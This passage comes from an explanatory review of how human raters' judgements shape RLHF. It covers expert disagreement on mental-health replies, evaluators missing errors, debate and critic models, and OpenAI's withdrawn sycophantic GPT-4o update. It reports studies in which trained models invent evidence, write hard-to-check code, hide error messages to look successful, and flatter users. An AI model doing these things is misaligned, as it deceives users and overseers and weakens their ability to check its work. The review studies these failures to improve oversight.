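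A constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. They disagree every time, whereas shuffled ratings would match about half the time, so alpha is about −1. Yet they never disagree about which of two replies is better. Rater C came close to this pattern, giving 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Alpha was also slightly negative for three other factors, but that could be due to chance.

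Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most divisive. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of all three by 0.598 points for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.602 for hallucinations, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. These differences are modest, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be.

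### Three clinical outlooks

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Rater A put safety first and began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help the person.

Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe reply as a failure if it was so cold "that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again".

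Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances. A chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to, so Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply included an explicit statement that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it enough for a reply to include a suggestion to seek professional help and no claim to be therapy.

Both positions are defensible. A reminder may protect someone who has begun to treat the chatbot as a therapist, but it may also drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to.

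Some of the disagreement may still come from the rubric. A 4 for boundaries requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description, so raters A and C could agree on both facts and still give it a 4 and a 2. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the recommendation would have recorded that agreement and left open only how much a missing disclaimer matters.

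The harm scores also fit the interviews poorly. Rater C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that Rater C saw the most danger. But in their rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Either Rater C found the replies safer than the other two raters did, or Rater C read the scale backwards and part of the measured disagreement comes from that misunderstanding.

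### An average that describes neither view

Rater A gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and Rater C gave 163 of those replies a 2. Rater A considered the boundaries clear, while Rater C considered the disclaimer missing. The average of the two scores is 3, which in the rubric describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. A reward model trained on the average would learn to predict a judgement that neither psychiatrist made.

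Averages also hide the difference between a reply that everyone finds mediocre and one that divides people. Suppose a user writes that they no longer see the point of anything. The first reply gives a crisis number and little else. The second asks warmly about the person's day but mentions no crisis service. The third offers the number in a stock phrase, followed by a stock question. A safety-first clinician and one who cares most about engagement might score them like this:

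| Reply | Safety-first clinician | Engagement-centred clinician | Average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis number only | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Warm conversation only | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| A little of both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Training on the averages gives the policy no reason to prefer the first reply to the second, so irrelevant features such as length could decide between them. A developer who wanted to avoid replies that either clinician considers bad would choose the third, but couldn't identify it from the averages. Comparisons have the same problem when raters split evenly.

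Averaging the ratings of ten psychiatrists like these three would raise reliability from 0.27 to about 0.79 under a standard formula. But the average would still reflect the outlooks of the people hired, so a developer who recruited mostly from one school of therapy would get a different average.

### Other reasons for low agreement

The ratings came from only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so they show that such disagreement exists but not how common it is. Each psychiatrist scored every reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time.

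The ICC also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Suppose these differences contribute 0.25 to the variance of the ratings, while rater differences and random error together contribute 0.65. The ICC is then 0.28 (0.25/0.90). If the researchers added some terrible replies, such as advice to stop taking medication for psychosis, the variance from quality might rise to 1.5. The ICC would then be 0.70 (1.5/2.15), although the psychiatrists disagreed as much as before. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, note a similar problem with kappa, another chance-corrected measure, which falls when most items get the same label. The average score in the psychiatrists' study was close to 4, so the replies probably didn't vary much. But low reliability on similar replies still matters for RLHF, because raters usually choose between outputs of the same model.

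The psychiatrists gave scores, so some of their disagreement came from differences in strictness. Comparing replies instead would remove those differences, but the psychiatrists might still disagree. Rater C's scores for boundaries would leave about 85% of pairs tied, so they give little indication of which replies Rater C would have chosen. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose between responses based on principles of cognitive behavioural therapy, or rejected them all. Their agreement was close to chance for every model tested, and the highest kappa was 0.123.

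A psychiatrist usually knows a patient's history and can see how they look and behave, but these raters had only a few sentences. Rater B pointed out that each rater has to picture the user and may picture a different person. A single reply also can't show what the chatbot does next. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When a teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot set, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

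Clinicians can disagree about a diagnosis even when they see the patient. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual, in which the reliability of major depression diagnoses was only 0.28.

### Agreement in larger studies

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met particular benchmark criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

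Much of the physicians' agreement could be due to chance, because they said the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two physicians who answered at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Corrected for chance, the physicians' reliability was only about 0.36, not far above the psychiatrists' 0.27.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that only 2.4% of the variation in judgements came from some physicians being consistently stricter than others, while 15.8% depended on the criterion and the other 81.8% on the particular case. Rater C's uniformly low scores for boundaries therefore look unusual. A physician's outlook could still matter within that 81.8%, because someone who insists on disclaimers would fail some replies and pass others. That share would also include careless mistakes. Repeat judgements of the same case would have helped to separate these from differences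 in outlook, but no physician made any.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was 13.4% where only the medical knowledge was uncertain. Rater B's remark about imagining different patients fits this pattern. Fuller case histories might therefore reduce disagreement, although the effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

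HealthBench provides little evidence about crises. Flathers and colleagues found that 610 of its conversations concerned mental health, and clinicians classed only 19 of these as mainly about suicide or self-harm.

Agreement among experts varies widely across mental-health studies. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 simulated conversations, and pairs of them agreed on 89.4% of items about the chatbot's conduct. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. The *K-Bench* clinicians agreed least on the severity of a patient's suicide risk, at 65.7%, compared with 83.9% on the severity of self-harm. Experts may therefore sometimes disagree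 about how to answer a suicidal user because they disagree about how much danger the user is in.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that clinicians can agree. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three rating each conversation. Their overall alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists.

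The rating form probably explains part of this agreement. It had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about safety when needed. The conversations also ranged from best practice to potentially harmful, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters feedback. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its approach to care.

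Even so, the three clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements. In the most common disagreement, one clinician saw best practice and another saw a high potential for harm. High agreement also shows only that clinicians can apply the same standard. If a rubric gives no points for a disclaimer, Rater C could reliably record whether a reply contains one and still think the rubric is wrong.

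### What lay raters miss

Lay ratings aren't a good substitute for expert ratings, even when experts disagree. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that non-experts rated even inaccurate AI answers to medical questions as valid and trustworthy, and were inclined to follow potentially harmful advice.

Problems with emotional support can be subtler than false statements. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied whether replies endorse a user's interpretation of events. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she no longer cares, an endorsing reply accepts that explanation, while a reframing reply, which can be just as kind, suggests that the friend may have had another reason.

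The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default style, as a close friend, and as a therapist. As a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than as a therapist. They asked 94 American adults to rate 90 of the replies. These lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on those ratings would do little to discourage endorsement.

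The lay raters also had trouble recognising endorsement when asked to look for it. Two annotators with clinical training both marked 30 instances of it in the replies. The majority of lay raters found 18 of these (60%), compared with 86% of the instances of comforting. With only 30 instances, the true rate for endorsement could be from 42% to 75%.

Clinical training made judgements of endorsement more reliable, but they remained much less reliable than judgements of comforting. A single lay rater's judgements of endorsement had a reliability of 0.08. The trained annotators reached 0.40 on a related measure, compared with 0.80 for comforting. Endorsement can also be appropriate, since someone who has been treated badly may need to hear it. Experts may notice endorsement more often than lay raters but still disagree about whether it was appropriate.

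### Keeping disagreement and choosing an answer

Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion between experts would solve the problem, because it might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. They recommend that developers measure reliability separately for each factor and average scores only where reliability is adequate. On disputed factors, experts would state their clinical outlook before rating, and the developer would store that outlook with each score. Flathers and colleagues do something similar on a small scale. Three clinicians voted on which HealthBench conversations concerned mental health, and the released data include every vote as well as the majority decision.

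A model can then learn from the separate ratings. Jafari and colleagues cite one approach, jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues published in 2022. The model predicts how individual raters would judge an output, and the developer chooses which kinds of rater sit on the "jury" and in what proportions. In the example of the crisis number and the warm conversation, such a model would predict a 5 and a 2 instead of an average of 3.5, so the developer could see the conflict before deciding what to reward.

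Jafari and colleagues suggest that disagreement could also serve as a warning, with a deployed system acting more cautiously or passing the conversation to a person where experts diverge most. Human review would be hard to provide at the scale of a popular chatbot. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. Acting cautiously doesn't avoid the dispute either, because the safety-first and engagement-centred clinicians disagree about what caution requires.

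The main objection to all these methods is that a deployed model must still give a user in distress one answer rather than a distribution of clinical opinion. Predicting each group's judgement tells the developer who would object to a reply, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each group gets. For a crisis line, the developer can favour clinicians whose outlook suits that work. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work for a general-purpose chatbot, whose next user could be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. A model could ask which applies, or infer it from the conversation, and change its approach, but the researchers call this an open problem.

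Developers can also decide by explicit policy. OpenAI says it writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to desired and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations, reviews its policies with outside experts, then trains and tests models against the guides. An updated GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance on an automatic test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version.

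With a written policy, raters only have to judge whether a reply follows the rules, and they are more likely to agree on that. A policy also makes somebody responsible for the choice, whereas averaging the ratings settles it without anyone deciding. But the 92% compliance figure measures how well the model follows OpenAI's policy, and a clinician who shares Rater C's outlook could accept that figure and still object to the policy.

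## Question answering and code: errors that raters do not find

Two psychiatrists can disagree about a disclaimer without either being wrong. But whether a program sorts a list correctly is a matter of fact, and most questions about the events of a story have one answer that the text supports. Raters who find the facts should agree on these tasks, so their approval should mean that an output is correct.

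Raters often don't find the facts they need to judge an output. They may have three minutes for a story that takes twenty to read, or try a program on three inputs when it fails on a fourth. Researchers can measure how often this happens with benchmarks that come with an answer key or a full set of tests. Developers have neither for a new question from a user. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, matters most for training because each acceptance rewards an error.

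### Higher approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage.

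The other task used APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the students' judgments were right.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar stories and the other on chatbot users' votes on a public website. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program.

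Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but the evaluators approved of more outputs and made more mistakes.

| Before and after training | Stories, reward model for this task | Stories, general reward model | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
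| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions. Evaluators accepted about 41% of these wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward model and 65% afterwards. Developers normally respond to overoptimisation by collecting fresh ratings, but fresh ratings from these evaluators would have rewarded most of the trained model's wrong answers to these questions.

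The evaluators' effort did not drop after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). They were also paid more for correct verdicts. In each setting, at least 71% of them made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

Wen and colleagues found that the starting model often argued badly for wrong answers, for instance by defending one choice and then switching to the other. The trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. In an answer about open-access journals, it supported a wrong choice with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

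The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first one. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, though it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators found it harder to read and had to rely on their tests.

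Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and Wen and colleagues present the result as an unintended effect of ordinary RLHF. They did not compare more and less skilled evaluators, so the study can't show how much expertise would have helped.

### A rerun with the missing text restored

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the training was ordinary. They repeated the story task with the published code, and each of their trained models gave the same answer, A or B, almost every time. The original starting model also mostly gave one answer, choosing B 88.5% of the time.

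They traced this to missing text. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story.

The model in training therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether its answer was correct. The original model scored about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, close to chance. It could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

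Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In their repeat of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

They also removed the full story again but kept the newer model and its reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the slight fall in the original set-up also depended on the older model or how it was prompted. They did not test these two separately.

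The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs, which people find harder to read. They did not retrain a model on this task.

According to the post, Wen's team replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The lead researcher added that human judges in an earlier study of debate had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper doesn't mention the restrictions.

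The reply is somewhat convincing for the reward model, since a person with three minutes can't read a long story. But Wen's evaluators could at least search the passage, and the reward model didn't have it. The reply is less convincing for the model in training, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let that model see the story.

The rerun covered only one of the three original settings, the story task with the general reward model. It also had no human evaluators, so the false positive rate after the repairs is unknown. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still be more convincing than before when it gets the other 28% wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that the original experiment shows how strongly ordinary training leads models to do so.

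The human measurements still hold despite the critique, since evaluators did accept many more wrong answers from the trained models. But the story experiment is no longer good evidence about RLHF in general. It shows what can happen when a model can't find the answer and is trained on a score that can't check whether its answer is right. Developers can create that situation without a bug. For example, the model that scored research reports in Lv's study was given the reports but not their sources. The jump from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore shows how persuasive a small model can become under bad training conditions, but is little evidence of how often deployed models mislead people.

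The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, so the result shows a model learning to pass the shallow checks that people tend to use. It doesn't show the effect of training on people's ratings.

### Raters who know only part of the task

Wen's experiment treats evaluators as a group, but a program may need several kinds of knowledge to review. One engineer might spot a security hole and miss a slow database query, while another would do the reverse. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, represent this by adding a number β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

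P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A, B) · (r_A − r_B)))

β varies with both the rater and the pair they are judging. It is high for pairs within the rater's specialism and close to 0 for pairs they know nothing about. Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B. A rater with a β of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, while a rater with a β of 0.1 does so only 55% of the time. The usual training method gives both ratings the same weight.

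Daniels-Koch and Freedman measured how much this lowers performance, using four simulated raters who specialised in different parts of two control tasks. When they sent each comparison to the rater who knew most about it instead of a random one, the average final score rose from 259 to 890 for making a simulated figure walk, and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart. The pole results varied a great deal over the five runs. These figures are a best case because the program was given each rater's β, which a developer would have to estimate.

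Some pairs require expertise that no single specialist has. A rater choosing between a fast program with a security hole and a slow but safe one needs to understand both performance and security. The researchers tried asking mainly about pairs of similar outputs, so that one specialist could judge both. This helped a little on the walking task but lowered the score on the pole task, possibly because comparing similar outputs is less informative.

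In this theory, a rater's lack of knowledge only adds noise. Even a rater with a very low β chooses the better output slightly more than half the time, so enough ratings of the same pair would reveal which is better. The theory leaves out the worse case, in which most raters prefer a polished wrong answer.

Using agreement between raters as a sign of quality also assumes that they answer independently. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking the facts in AI research reports, describes second annotators who worked slightly outside their field and often deferred to the first annotator. Agreement rose without the labels becoming more accurate, so a developer who relied on agreement would have been misled.

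### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who reason sensibly but see only part of the model's behaviour. In one example, an AI assistant tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or add a command that discards it. The rater sees only the log, so a clean log could mean that the assistant changed nothing or that it hid a failure.

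Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing happened and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so the rater values that log at −1 on average. The rater values the log with the error message at −5. Both installations failed, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the rater prefers the clean log about 98% of the time, so training would teach the assistant to discard error messages.

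Lang and colleagues call the gap between how good behaviour looks and how good it is the overestimation error when it looks too good, and the underestimation error when it looks too bad. The hidden failure has an overestimation error of 4. Averaged over everything a policy does, its apparent value minus its true value is

average overestimation error − average underestimation error

RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If this isn't truly the best policy, it looks at least as good as the best one but is worth less. Raters must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

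Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, because the policy's behaviour looks better than it is. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. They call the second outcome overjustification, in which the policy performs worse in order to make its good work visible. For example, an assistant might fill a log with needless detail to show that each step succeeded.

The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that the reward model has learned perfectly from unlimited comparisons, so more ratings would not help. Experience with the assistant might help, because an engineer who knew that it often discards error messages would trust its clean logs less. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if an ideally rational rater knows exactly how the policy behaves, but a developer with that knowledge would have little need for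 ratings.

### Correcting the ratings for what raters could know

Developers could change how the reward model interprets raters' choices instead of finding better raters. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater values. For example, if raters rarely have time to check dates, their choice of an answer with a wrong date is weak evidence that they don't care about accuracy. In a test with unreliable raters, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

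Lang and colleagues analyse a similar correction for raters who see only part of what happened. If the developer knows what raters believed when they chose, the developer can sometimes infer what they value from their choices, but sometimes several possibilities remain. A wrong assumption about the raters could introduce new errors. To learn how often raters miss a wrong date, a developer needs some answers whose dates someone has checked, so the correction still depends on expert work or a known answer.

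Raters' beliefs about the model can also change their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the short route, but training an imperfect driver to take it would be dangerous. In an experiment with people, changing participants' beliefs about what the system could do changed their preferences.

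### AI critics for code

The main response to these problems is to help raters find the errors, as model-written criticisms did with summaries. Code seems well suited to this approach because a bug that is hard to find can be easy to confirm once someone points it out.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked whether each file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer who knows Python can quickly confirm this by thinking of a folder called /safedir2.

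To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and recorded each change. They then compared several reviews of each altered program, using the records to check them. Raters agreed more often about reviews when they could see a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

The contractors came from the pool that rated outputs for ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. When they reviewed code themselves, they took about 50 minutes per example and could run the program, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's review to the contractor's 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of those errors, so this result doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds errors that people miss.

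McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why the contractors did worse. They attributed the difference mostly to the contractors making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. Reviewers with more expertise might therefore have made up only part of the difference.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Reviews with more claims identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, with fewer false alarms, and wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They contributed mainly by rejecting bad suggestions.

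The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer alongside its criticism. In 24% of these cases, reviewers said the criticism had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without criticisms, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The critic chose which answers the first group reviewed, so the difference partly reflects its ability to pick out suspicious answers. That ability would also be useful, since developers could send those answers to their best raters.

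McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent errors of their own, which adding raters would not average out. The programs were short, usually a single block of code, whereas a bug in a large project may involve several files.

A critic's comments can also be wrong, so somebody has to judge them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes an encouraging test of this. People answered the questions less accurately than the AI, but did better when they judged AI outputs. On one set of mathematics questions, the AI's answers were right 46.09% of the time, and people who criticised them were right 53.12% of the time. When people judged the AI's criticisms of answers, they were right 56.25% of the time, about 9 points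 more often than the criticisms were, but still wrong on nearly half the questions.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people without specialist knowledge could get correct answers out of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Participants answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects, or four-option QuALITY questions about a story they had five minutes to read.

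In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 192 people. They chose two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so that participants would rarely know the answer already. They told participants the model was usually but not always right.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
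| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Stories with a time limit (Bowman and colleagues) | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |

Bowman's participants did better than either the AI alone or people alone, while Recchia's would have done better by accepting whatever the model said. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data to find out why. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. This could be because participants used a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's first reply.

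That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit would shrink as models learned more. It would raise accuracy even if nobody detected an error in the model's reasoning. The explanation fits the exam questions better than the timed stories, because participants could search the stories to check what the assistant told them.

Bowman and colleagues also removed one participant from each group of five for doing too well alone. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories, both above the average that the others reached with the assistant. The exclusion makes sense because the researchers wanted to study people who lacked the relevant skills, but a developer who only wanted accurate ratings might do better to hire the two who were removed.

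The remaining participants sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant sounded confident and they knew too little to object. When their combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Unlike raters of new outputs, they saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the assistant.

Recchia and colleagues tried to make participants more sceptical by first showing half of them the model's arguments for both options. This made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not clearly better than the other group's 69%. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

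### Judging a debate

A chatbot that gives one answer has no incentive to point out that answer's weaknesses. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's errors to a judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't, so the judges stood in for non-experts. A program marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they matched the story.

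Human judges who could not read a story chose the right one of two answers to questions about it 88% of the time after a debate. They were right 78% of the time with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% of the time with no help. In earlier research, people who could read the story were right 89% of the time on similarly difficult questions, though they had four options instead of two.

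Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. In tests with AI judges, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side arguing for the correct answer more, but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, because it helped wrong advisers more.

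Like the single adviser, the models in Wen's story task had no opponent to challenge their claims. They were trained to convince a reward model. A quotation check like Khan's would have exposed the quotations they invented, but not real ones taken out of context.

This success depends partly on the task. The only difference between Khan's debaters and the judges was that the debaters had read the story, and a short quotation could often settle the question. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. In a dispute about a program, running the code could provide evidence, but a lay judge might have no similar way to check a specialised scientific argument.

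Debate also did better than a single adviser in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when a single adviser disagreed with their initial beliefs. It fell most among those who initially held mainstream scientific views, from 65.5% to 52.6%.

Debates can mislead people as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident judges of manipulated debates were right less than half the time, and judges who reported more relevant expertise did no better.

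### Evidence helps more than verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested different kinds of help for raters judging the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individual raters without special training in fact-checking were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority judgment was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

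The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, getting 60.5% of them right, while the raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Raters could improve on an AI that was more accurate overall because different sentences were difficult for each.

The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Showing its verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely too much on the AI. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked best and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. To reach that figure, people must have judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly. The evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

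In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then research the questions online. The participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 had also guided their research. They had read a full argument for one answer before they saw any evidence, and probably looked for evidence that supported it. Jain and colleagues got their best result by leaving out the AI's argument, so the order and content of what raters see may matter as much as whether they have evidence.

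As Jain's raters gained practice, the search results stopped improving their accuracy, and help that pushed them towards a verdict began to reduce it. An assistant that helps new raters can therefore become useless or harmful once they are experienced, so developers would have to keep measuring how it affects raters' judgments of sentences already known to be accurate or inaccurate.

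## Chat assistants: training on the approval of users and paid raters

Jain's raters judged one sentence at a time and could look at search results. A ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button judges a whole reply, often about their own life and with nothing on the screen to check it against. The user knows best whether the reply pleased them, and the clicks cost the developer almost nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update after adding these clicks to the reward used to train it.

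### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that there was a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

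OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.4, so a developer who tested the two changes separately would see no problem. Adding both puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, so training makes flattery more common.

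OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Neither of its two accounts describes retraining the model without that feedback, so the size of the feedback's effect is unknown.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. The model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so OpenAI was checking the model with much the same kind of feedback it had added to the training. If users like being flattered, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model.

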